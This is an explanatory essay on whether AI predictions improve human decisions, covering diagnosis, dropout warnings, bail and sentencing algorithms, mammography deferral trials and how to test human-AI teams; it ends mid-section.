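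John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, made a similar complaint about the essay's sources. IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, quotes him objecting that some of the studies the essay cites are simulations and that others contradict its conclusion. Owens reports that the Association's framework for doctors' role, published the same week as the essay, names human connection, clinical judgment and responsible use of technology as lasting duties of a physician. Whyte told Owens that carrying out a diagnostic test isn't in itself practicing medicine, and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them.

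Two other doctors, Parsons and Rodman, accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They still want a clinician to weigh each patient's circumstances, accept the risk of a treatment and take responsibility for the result, however accurate AI becomes. Better scores for AI alone can't refute this argument, because it doesn't assume that doctors improve accuracy. But if a doctor's involvement does lower accuracy, patients get less accurate decisions in exchange for having someone accountable.

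Wachter compares doctors to doormen, who do more than open doors. A building's owners may replace the doorman with an automatic door and notice only later what else he did. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that doctors, unlike doormen, make mistakes that kill people. They cite estimates that American doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. They compare keeping a doctor involved to letting people drive cars with automatic safety features, and say those cars kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would.

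Doctors' errors show how much room there is for improvement, but not how many of those errors an AI working alone would avoid or what new ones it would make. People can argue for Waymo's driverless cars using data on crashes and deaths on real roads, but there is no comparable record yet for AI that treats patients without a doctor.

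## Why an accurate prediction may not improve the decision

An accurate prediction may help no one, even if the person who reads it believes it. The model's remaining mistakes may be the ones that do the most harm, or there may be no useful way to act on its predictions. Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome, so that the model's accuracy no longer shows whether it is helping. The person deciding may have aims that the accuracy score doesn't measure.

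### What each mistake costs

Suppose a clinic uses a model to choose which patients should have a biopsy for cancer, and its doctors think that missing a cancer is four times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. For a patient whose risk of cancer is p, the expected harm of doing nothing is 4 × p, and the expected harm of a biopsy is 1 × (1 − p). The two are equal when p is 1/(4 + 1), or 20%, so the clinic should do a biopsy when the risk is above 20%. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* uses the same conversion from relative harms to a risk threshold.

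Net benefit uses this threshold to put good and bad results on one scale:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p/(1 − p).

TP is the number of true positives (here, patients with cancer who get a biopsy), FP is the number of false positives (patients without cancer who get one), and N is the number of patients. At a threshold of 20%, p/(1 − p) is a quarter, so four unnecessary biopsies cancel out one cancer found. The table compares two models for 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have cancer.

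| Policy | Cancers found | Unnecessary biopsies | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow model A | 60 | 100 | 0.035 |
| Follow model B | 50 | 90 | 0.0275 |
| Biopsy everyone | 100 | 900 | −0.125 |
| Biopsy no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For model A, the sum is 0.06 − 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.035. Per 1,000 patients, it finds ten more cancers than model B but causes ten more unnecessary biopsies, which count as 2.5 fewer cancers found. Its lead of 0.0075 is therefore equivalent to finding 7.5 more cancers.

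Model B could still have the higher AUC. Suppose the two models sort the patients like this:

| Model | Stated risk | Patients | With cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37.5% | 160 | 60 |
| A | 4.8% | 840 | 40 |
| B | 35.7% | 140 | 50 |
| B | 11.1% | 450 | 50 |
| B | 0% | 410 | 0 |

Both models are calibrated, but model A has an AUC of about 0.74 and model B one of about 0.81. Model B has the higher AUC because it separates patients with an 11% risk from patients with none. But both groups are below 20%, so the clinic makes the same decision for both and gains nothing from the distinction.

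Model B would be more useful to a clinic with a lower threshold. If doctors thought a missed cancer was 11.5 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the threshold would be 8%. They would then also biopsy model B's middle group, and its net benefit would be 0.057, compared with 0.051 for model A. Neither model is better in general, and a clinic can't choose between them by AUC alone because the AUC doesn't account for how bad each kind of error is.

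Doctors face this choice with real models, such as the two in *Decision curve analysis* that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One had an AUC of 0.67 but was somewhat miscalibrated, and the other had an AUC of 0.61. Net benefit reflects both how well a model ranks patients by risk and how well it is calibrated, since a miscalibrated model puts some patients on the wrong side of the threshold. Because reasonable people choose different thresholds, a decision curve shows the net benefit across a range of them, alongside the results of treating everyone and treating no one.

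Net benefit is still calculated from recorded cases. It assumes that doctors follow the threshold exactly and counts every true positive equally, whether or not treatment would have helped the patient.

### A warning system with little to show for it

A score is useful only if someone acts differently because of it and the new action works. A school counsellor who knows that a boy has missed half his lessons learns little from a score that puts him at high risk of dropping out. The AUC doesn't measure how much the score adds, because it compares the score with guessing rather than with what the counsellor already knew.

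Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. It predicted whether each middle-school student would finish high school on time, using more than 40 facts such as test scores, family income and school size. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports that the system's predictions for about 215,000 students had an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of students labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labeled high-risk.

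The researchers tested whether the labels helped by comparing students just on either side of a cut-off. Two students whose scores differ by a fraction of a point are almost alike, but one gets a high-risk label, and the school is supposed to attend to that student first. If the labels lead to useful help, students just on the high-risk side should graduate at a higher rate than those just on the other side.

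| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% interval | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 | 2,746 |

Neither estimate rules out an effect of zero, even though the analysis covered only districts that logged on to the system at least once a year. This doesn't show that the labels were useless. A real gain of 4.8 points would be large, roughly the gap in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. The method also measures the effect only near the cut-offs, so it doesn't measure the effect on students at the very highest risk.

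Randomised trials of similar systems give further reason for doubt. Perdomo and colleagues cite a trial in 73 schools with about 38,000 students. After a year, the schools with a warning system had slightly less chronic absence, but no fewer suspensions and no fewer students with low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Both trials were too short to measure graduation.

One likely reason is that schools didn't know what to do with the warnings. The department advised them to start with the high-risk students and offered training. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it didn't prescribe how to act on the scores or systematically record what schools did. A label might lead to tutoring in one school and no action in another.

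Although the system ranked students well overall, its ranking could also send help to the wrong students. Among students whose real chance of graduating was 80%, the system gave White students a predicted chance of about 35% and non-White students about 60%. A school that helped students with the lowest predictions first would reach these White students before the non-White students, even though both groups were equally likely to drop out.

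### Choosing schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything known about each student and another only on facts about the school and district, such as average test scores and local incomes. For each model, they took the 11% of students with the lowest predicted chance of graduating, the share that the state labels high-risk. In the full model's group, 61% graduated, compared with 68% in the school-based model's group.

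The full model is more accurate, but the researchers argue that its added accuracy doesn't make the help more valuable. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade, so either model would pick about 7,150. If extra help raises any struggling student's chance of graduating by five percentage points, it produces about 360 more graduates whichever list the state uses.

That conclusion depends on the help raising every student's chance of graduating by the same number of percentage points. If the help instead prevented one dropout in eight, the full model's list would yield about 350 extra graduates and the school-based list about 285. The school-based list could also yield more graduates than the full model's, because its students had better attendance and test scores and might need less help to graduate. Nobody knows which is more likely, since Wisconsin has no good record of which help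 worked.

The school-based list has a more obvious weakness, because it gives every student in the same environment the same score and so overlooks struggling students in successful schools. It left out about 10% of all students even though the full model put their chance of graduating below 90%. But the list is easy to produce, and it points to remedies such as smaller classes that a school can't give to one student at a time. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that the approach was "much more actionable". Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts, and the state can identify them without a model.

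### Predictions that come true because people act on them

When people's decisions can change the outcome a model predicts, its measured accuracy depends partly on what they do with its predictions. Treatment can change whether a patient survives, for example, and supervision can change whether a parolee reoffends. The cancer example avoids this problem because a biopsy doesn't change whether a patient has cancer.

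A model's accuracy can hide serious harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hypothetical cancer centre. The centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer, but wants to treat fewer of these patients because the side effects are unpleasant. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and stops treating the patients with the worse outlook, who are those with fast-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has stopped treating the patients whom radiotherapy was helping.

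The table adds invented numbers, with 100 patients in each group and a treatment that does nothing for slow-growing tumours.

| Policy | Survival, slow-growing tumours | Survival, fast-growing tumours | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 70% | 30% | 0.70 |

Under the new policy, twenty more patients die within six months, but the model's AUC rises. The model predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do worse, and withholding treatment from them made the difference in outcomes larger. Anyone who monitored only the AUC would think the policy was a success.

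A model's measured accuracy can fall because the model helped patients. Suppose a model identifies one group of 100 people with a 30% risk of a heart attack and another group of 100 with a 10% risk. Doctors give the first group a drug that halves its risk to 15%. This prevents 15 heart attacks, but the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer. A hospital that withdrew models when their AUC fell would withdraw this model even though it helped prevent heart attacks.

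Checking calibration helps only a little. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 30% survive, which is a sign that something has changed. But the heart attack model would fail the same check, because it predicts a risk of 30% and the observed risk is 15%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, in the simple setting they analyse, that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it, any treatment changes it led to had no effect on the outcome, so the model was useless for choosing treatments.

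The proofs cover a model that uses one yes-or-no feature, in a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. In that setting, one can tell whether the model did harm from whether its AUC rose or fell, if one also knows the old policy and whether doctors now treat the patients with the better or the worse outlook. Most hospitals already treat some patients and not others, so they can't apply the rule directly. The simulations are more worrying for these hospitals, because harmful models kept or improved their AUC even without unusually strong treatment effects.

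Doctors do use predictions to decide whom to treat. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that is expected to be futile. That is sensible if the treatment is futile for them, but the score's accuracy can't show this. To find out, someone has to compare similar patients who did and didn't receive the treatment.

The Wisconsin system has the same ambiguity. As Perdomo and colleagues point out, a high-risk label should lead the school to step in and help the student graduate, which would make the prediction wrong. The system's AUC fell from 0.86 in an early evaluation to 0.80 later. This could mean that schools had helped some high-risk students, or that the model was less accurate on new students than its developers had expected.

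### Outcomes that the decision hides

Researchers can still record the outcome of a patient who goes without radiotherapy, but some decisions prevent the predicted event from happening. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody learns whether he would have missed it if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision-maker's choices determine which outcomes, or labels, they can observe.

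Suppose a bail judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them (20%) miss a court date or are arrested again. An algorithm would also release 80, but ten of those are people the judge jailed. Twelve of those 16 are among the 70 defendants whom both would release. The court has no record of how the other ten would have behaved if released. The algorithm's misconduct rate could therefore be anywhere from 15% (12 of 80) to 27.5% (22 of 80), and no one can tell from the court's records whether it would be lower than the judge's.

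It is tempting to fill the gap with the results of released defendants who have similar scores. But the judge may have released them because of something the score leaves out, such as a steady job or a relative who came to court. They would then be safer than the jailed defendants with the same scores, and the algorithm would look better than it is. (Researchers who study overrides in probation mostly avoid this problem, because everyone in their data is living in the community and can be arrested.)

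The two main ways around the problem are to compare judges who release different shares of similar defendants and to show the score in only a random selection of cases. Researchers have used both to study bail.

### Sentencing judges with several aims

A score can also fail to improve an outcome because the decision-maker has other goals. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied judges in Virginia who received predictions of future offending when they sentenced people for felonies. In an earlier working paper, Stevenson and Doleac reported that defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones. But there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and the judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

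The scores were also explicitly meant to lower the prison population, according to the abstract of a talk by Stevenson in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI’s 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021). There was no net reduction, which can happen when longer sentences for some people cancel out shorter ones for others.

According to the published paper, judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, "suggestive of alternative objectives". Sentencing law allows a judge to consider how serious the crime was and how much the offender is to blame, as well as the risk of another crime, and these can conflict. Young people reoffend more often, for example, but a judge may think a 19-year-old less blameworthy than a 40-year-old who did the same thing. Giving the 19-year-old a shorter sentence despite a higher risk score isn't a mistake in prediction.

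Designers can't easily solve this by building their own aims into the score. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites an argument by Cowgill and Stevenson that doing so could backfire, because decision-makers who don't share those aims may ignore the score.

### Bail judges compared with an algorithm

Bail is a better test of judges' skill at prediction because the law often gives them a narrower aim. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a city where judges are supposed to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low. Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ends. Judges may consider a fact about the defendant only if it is relevant to the risk of misconduct.

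The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge saw two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation. The algorithm recommended detention in about 16% of cases, and judges released 54% of those defendants. They detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing. Overall, judges went against the recommendation in 18% of cases.

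A judge who jails more people will see less misconduct even if she is no good at predicting it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85% of her defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 85% with the lowest scores.

That estimate has to include people whom the judge jailed, so the researchers used differences between judges. Cases went to whichever judge was on duty, so all the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone with a score below a given level, and others released fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate for these defendants against her release rate, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. Without this step, they would have had to allow for the jailed defendants all behaving well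 or all behaving badly, and the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

On average, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have at the same release rates, an increase of 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10%, or about six judges, did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override. These are estimates for the whole group, and the figures for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the six who did better.

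The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. To test this, the researchers built a model for each group that imitated its decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The better judges made more accurate decisions than their model, while the weaker judges made less accurate ones than theirs. The extra information therefore helped the better judges and misled the weaker ones.

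Weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and the better judges to mental health, drug use and money. The two groups didn't differ in years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

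A lack of skill is the more likely explanation for most of the gap, though other aims could still explain part of the result. A judge who cares only about violent crime, for example, would look unskilled on a measure that also counts missed court dates. But Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted each kind of misconduct separately, weighted them by their cost to society, or looked at groups of defendants by age, race and charge. The abstract of the version for the *Review of Economic Studies* still gives the 90% figure.

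### Judges protecting themselves

A judge can also follow a recommendation for reasons that have nothing to do with the defendant. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They went back to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. The judges probably didn't trust the algorithm more for those few weeks. Like probation officers, they had more to fear from being too lenient than from being too strict, especially during a campaign.

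A recommendation can also make leniency safer for the person deciding. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges got recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that it made mistakes less damaging to the judges, who could point to the recommendation if something went wrong. If so, two courts with equally accurate scores could get different results, depending on what they recommend at each score and whom the public blames.

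### A randomised trial in Dane County

The strongest way to measure what a score adds is to show it in some cases and withhold it in others at random. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, did this with the Public Safety Assessment. This points table uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the trial as the first field experiment of its kind.

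*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The judge could release a defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demand cash bail. The table uses case counts from a 2024 version of the paper.

| | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and recommendation agree | 69.9% | 75.5% |
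| Only the recommendation is for cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Only the judge chooses cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge imposes cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the score made the judge agree with it a little more often, but barely changed the share of defendants who got cash bail. The researchers then tested whether seeing the score made the judge's decisions more accurate. They counted cash bail as a false positive if the defendant would have committed no new crime on a signature bond, and a signature bond as a false negative if the defendant committed a new crime.

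Nobody can see how a defendant given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, but random assignment still lets us compare the two groups. Suppose 75% of defendants in each group would behave well on a signature bond. If 60% of the first group got a signature bond and behaved well, the remaining 15% who would have behaved well got cash bail unnecessarily. If 62% of the second group got a signature bond and behaved well, the unnecessary share is 13%. The two-point difference would be the same if 70% or 80% of each group, rather than 75%, would behave well on a signature bond.

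The judge already had most of the information the score could add, and showing the score made no significant difference to false positives, false negatives or the overall error rate. The researchers found that it was most worth showing for the few defendants with high scores on all three risks, and showing it only for them would have cut the error rate by about one percentage point.

The formula alone did not set bail for any defendant in the trial, so its errors can only be estimated as a range. But it would clearly have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. The same was true of Llama 3, an older Meta language model, when the researchers gave it the same facts.

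This result can be reconciled with the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, in which the algorithm beat most judges, because that study compared judges and the algorithm at the same release rate. In Dane County, the formula recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while the judge imposed it on about 25%. A harsher policy will usually produce more false positives, even if it ranks defendants just as well. The recommendation was a poor replacement for the judge as it stood, but that might change if the county set a higher cut-off for cash bail.

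Whether the judge or the formula is better also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, as it did with the biopsies. The evidence clearly favours the judge only if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime by someone on a signature bond. Anyone who holds that view should demand cash bail only when the risk of a new crime is above 64% (1.78/2.78). For people who worry more about new crimes, the results don't clearly favour either the judge or the formula.

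These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. They also acknowledge that the method is based only on what would happen if a defendant were released on a signature bond. If a defendant would commit a new crime whether or not he had to pay, cash bail counts as the correct decision even though it would not prevent the crime.

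*Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a second trial of the same instrument, in Utah, to evaluate the instrument and look for ways to improve it. The paper also notes that a judge's decision to release someone doesn't always get that person out of jail. The defendant may have broken the terms of release in another case, be wanted by immigration officers, or need detoxification or a psychiatric evaluation first.

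## Arrangements that raise joint accuracy, and how to test them

Most of the experiments so far tested one arrangement, in which a person sees the model's output on every case and then decides. Alternatively, a formula can combine separate judgments from the person and the model, the model can decide some cases and leave the rest to people, or a rule can limit how far people may depart from the model. Each of these has raised accuracy in some studies. To know whether one will work there, a hospital or company needs a record of which cases people get wrong and which the model gets wrong.

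### Merging separate answers

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, statistically combined doctors' and language models' diagnoses of 2,133 written medical cases. Doctors on an online platform had submitted 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses for these cases, and five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each gave its five most likely. Doctors and models often use different words for the same disease, so software first matched every answer to a code in a standard medical vocabulary.

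The formula gives a diagnosis one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on. It multiplies these points by a weight for whoever made the list, then adds up the results from all the lists. Suppose a doctor with a weight of 1 lists gout and then infection, and a model with a weight of 1.5 lists infection and then psoriatic arthritis. Infection gets 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 points, gout gets 1 and psoriatic arthritis gets 0.75, so infection comes first. The researchers set the weights using a fifth of the cases and tested the formula on the rest. They gave all doctors the same weight because many had diagnosed only one or a few cases.

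The five models together did better than 85% of the doctors, but adding a single doctor's list still made them more accurate. Each model's list missed the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual doctor had listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average doctor, generally improved the doctors' results slightly.

This arrangement saves no time, since a doctor still has to diagnose every case. The models also date from 2023 and 2024. A stronger model would miss fewer diagnoses, so doctors would have less to add and the old weights would give them too much influence.

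*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler rule that needs no weights. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers used more than 41,000 recorded judgments, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrest, to calculate how accurate the rule would have been. It was more accurate than people who had received the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

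The two arrangements differ only in how they settle disagreements, which arose in about a third of cases. The table applies the average rates to 100 cases.

| Disagreements | Right answers from an advised person | Right answers from a second person |
|---|---|---|
| 21 in which the AI is right | 7.1 (34%) | 14.9 (71%) |
| 13 in which the AI is wrong | 10.4 (80%) | 6.1 (47%) |
| **All 34** | **17.5** | **21.0** |

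People who had already formed an opinion rarely changed it, even when the AI was right. A second person had no opinion to defend, but often made the same mistake as the AI on difficult cases.

Following the AI in every disagreement would also have produced 21 right answers, so on these averages the rule is only as accurate as the AI alone. It also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. The rule did better when the second person was a strong performer, which suggests saving the most experienced staff for the disagreements. It did worst on fake hotel reviews, where the tie-breaker was little better than chance. The results are also reconstructed from past judgments, and people who know they are settling a dispute with an AI might judge differently.

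### Letting the model decide some cases

In a deferral system, the model decides the cases it is likely to get right and passes the others to people. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, built one for medical images called CoDoC, which works with an existing diagnostic AI without changing it. For each past case, the developers supply the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. CoDoC then estimates whether the AI or the clinicians are more likely to be right at each score. For example, if the AI is right on 95% of scans with scores near 0.9 and radiologists are right on 90%, the AI decides those scans. If the figures for scores near 0.5 are 60% and 80%, radiologists decide.

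Because cancers are rare in screening, many cut-offs can fit the past cases equally well. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores instead of choosing whichever cut-off happened to work best.

The researchers tested it on mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had biopsy-confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. Two radiologists normally read each scan in England, and a third opinion may settle a disagreement.

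| Who decides | Cancers detected | Women without cancer correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| AI, deferring to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| AI, deferring to two readers | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The arrangement in the last row achieved complementarity on both measures and cut radiologists' workload by 66%. Dvijotham and colleagues report that it produced 25% fewer false alarms than two readers did, though the percentages in the table imply a reduction of about 20%.

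Their claim for the fourth row is weaker. They call this version more accurate than two readers, and it needs a radiologist for only about 15% of scans. But they counted a result as no worse if it fell short by less than five percentage points, and this version detected 3.2 percentage points fewer of the cancers. In their sample, it missed about 13 more cancers and raised about 100 fewer false alarms. Leaving aside the time saved, it is an improvement only for someone who thinks a missed cancer is less than about eight times as bad as a false alarm.

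Deferral can also fail completely. The researchers tried CoDoC with five commercial AI systems that detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays. It reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of them, but with the other two, no rule based on the AI's score could have produced a significant improvement. Deferral helps only if clinicians do better than the AI in some range of scores, and a validation study of the AI alone can't show whether they do.

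CoDoC's results come from old scans, in what Google DeepMind (2023) called "hypothetical medical settings". Radiologists who know that an AI has already cleared the easy scans may read the remaining ones differently.

### A trial with 106,000 women

The MASAI trial tested a more cautious division of work on real patients. An AI scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans went to a single reader. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

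*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, which cover two years of follow-up. Interval cancers are diagnosed between one screening and the next, when the earlier screening either missed them or took place before they were visible. The first row comes from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review.

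| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The trial mainly tested whether this reduction would lead to more missed cancers. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, which excludes the 20% increase that the researchers had set as the limit, but leaves open whether AI reduced interval cancers.

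The gain in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding any extra cancer raises it. The AI group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 found at screening but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some women will have benefited from an earlier diagnosis, but others may have been treated for a tumour that would never have harmed them. The gain in sensitivity was for invasive cancers, which is encouraging, but two years of follow-up is too short to show whether fewer women will die.

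MASAI had no AI-only group, so it can't show complementarity. The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD comes closer. According to the same systematic review, one radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many. Neither was inferior to two radiologists.

### Allowing small changes

Another arrangement lets people change the model's answer, but only slightly. In a study of modifiable forecasts, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 people to predict how 20 high school students had ranked on a mathematics test. Everyone learned that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to use either their own forecasts or the model's unchanged. In a second group, people who chose the model could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and in a third, they could replace 10 of the 20.

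People were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could change its forecasts, and they predicted more accurately as a result. In a second experiment, how much they could change the forecasts hardly affected whether they chose the model, so a tight limit can keep most of the benefit. In a third experiment, people with a limit were about as satisfied as people without one, and did better after they had received feedback.

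A limit of 10 percentiles keeps people from making the model's forecast more than 10 percentiles worse, but also from making it more than 10 better, however good their reason. It would have been a bad choice for the companies whose planners adjusted sales forecasts, because the planners' large changes tended to help and their small ones often did harm. A limit suits tasks in which people rarely have important information that the model lacks. A company can find out whether its task is like that by checking which past changes reduced the error.

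The benefit also depends on what people would otherwise use. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave 292 people in Switzerland a similar task, but let them choose between almost identical recommendations from a statistical model and another person. People chose the model 66% of the time when they couldn't change its recommendations, and 7 points more often when they could change them freely. But their changes made the predictions less accurate, and they were less likely to correct recommendations with large errors than those with small ones. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants would otherwise have used their own, less accurate forecasts, so they gained by using the model more. Here both sources were equally accurate, so choosing the model more often couldn't improve accuracy, and only people's changes to the recommendations could affect it.

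### When the model or the patients change

An arrangement that fits one model may not fit the next version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a commercial mammography AI on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The AUC was 0.908 for the older version and 0.928 for the newer one. Of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the older version gave the top risk score to 642 and the newer version to 689.

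The newer version did no better on the 200 interval cancers, which radiologists had not found. It gave 89 of them the top score, and the older version gave 90. The update took the top score from 24 of the cancers and gave it to 23 others. Both radiologists had judged 20 of those 24 scans to be normal. If a screening programme gave a second reader only to scans with the top score, all 24 would have lost their second reader after the update. The AUC rose because the AI got better at recognising cancers that radiologists were already finding.

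A change in the patients can have the same effect. Suppose an AI always predicts "no cancer" for scores in some range, and 2% of women with those scores have cancer. The AI is right 98% of the time, so if radiologists are right 95% of the time, a deferral system will leave these cases to the AI. At a clinic where 8% of women with those scores have cancer, the AI is right only 92% of the time. Radiologists should now decide these cases, but a system with the old rule will still leave them to the AI.

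Deferral makes this hard to discover, because nobody records what radiologists would have said about the cases the AI decides. A clinic can keep its rule up to date by sending a small random sample of those cases to radiologists without showing them the AI's answer. It could use the same kind of sample to check whether the weights in a formula, or a limit on changes, still make sense.

### What a test should record

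A sound test measures the human alone, the model alone and the team on the same cases. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study, measured the first two on the same 257,671 mammograms. If the team and the model work on different cases, some of the difference in their accuracy will come from how hard those cases were.

The test should also record each person's judgment before they see the model's. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) uses such records to calculate a correction rate, the share of wrong first diagnoses that doctors put right after seeing the AI's suggestion, and a misleading rate, the share of right first diagnoses that they changed to wrong ones. The paper subtracts the second rate from the first to get an overall benefit, but the result can be positive even when doctors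 become less accurate, because the two rates apply to different numbers of cases. If doctors are right at first in 70 of 100 cases, a correction rate of 40% adds 12 right answers and a misleading rate of 20% removes 14. Accuracy falls to 68%, although the difference between the rates is plus 20 points.

People who expect advice may try less hard on their first answer, so the test also needs a separate group that never gets advice. If the order of advice affects the result, as it did in one of the diagnosis trials, the test should use the order people will use at work.

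The outcome used to score a model must not depend on the model or on the people it is compared with. The Danish study counted a woman as having cancer if a biopsy confirmed it, and as healthy if she stayed free of cancer for 24 months. This is a good standard, but it slightly favours the radiologists, because a woman could have a biopsy if they suspected cancer but not if only the AI flagged it. In that case, a slow-growing tumour might not have appeared within two years, and the study would have counted the AI's correct answer as a false alarm. If a hospital used the AI to choose who has a biopsy, the standard would favour the AI instead.

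Finally, the test should account for how bad each kind of mistake is and how much time people spend. A tie-breaking rule that is only as accurate as the AI alone but takes up a second doctor's time in a third of cases isn't an improvement, unless the hospital needs people to make the decision for other reasons.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its team is 3 percentage points more accurate than the model alone. It can learn which is more accurate only from the cases that exactly one of them gets right.

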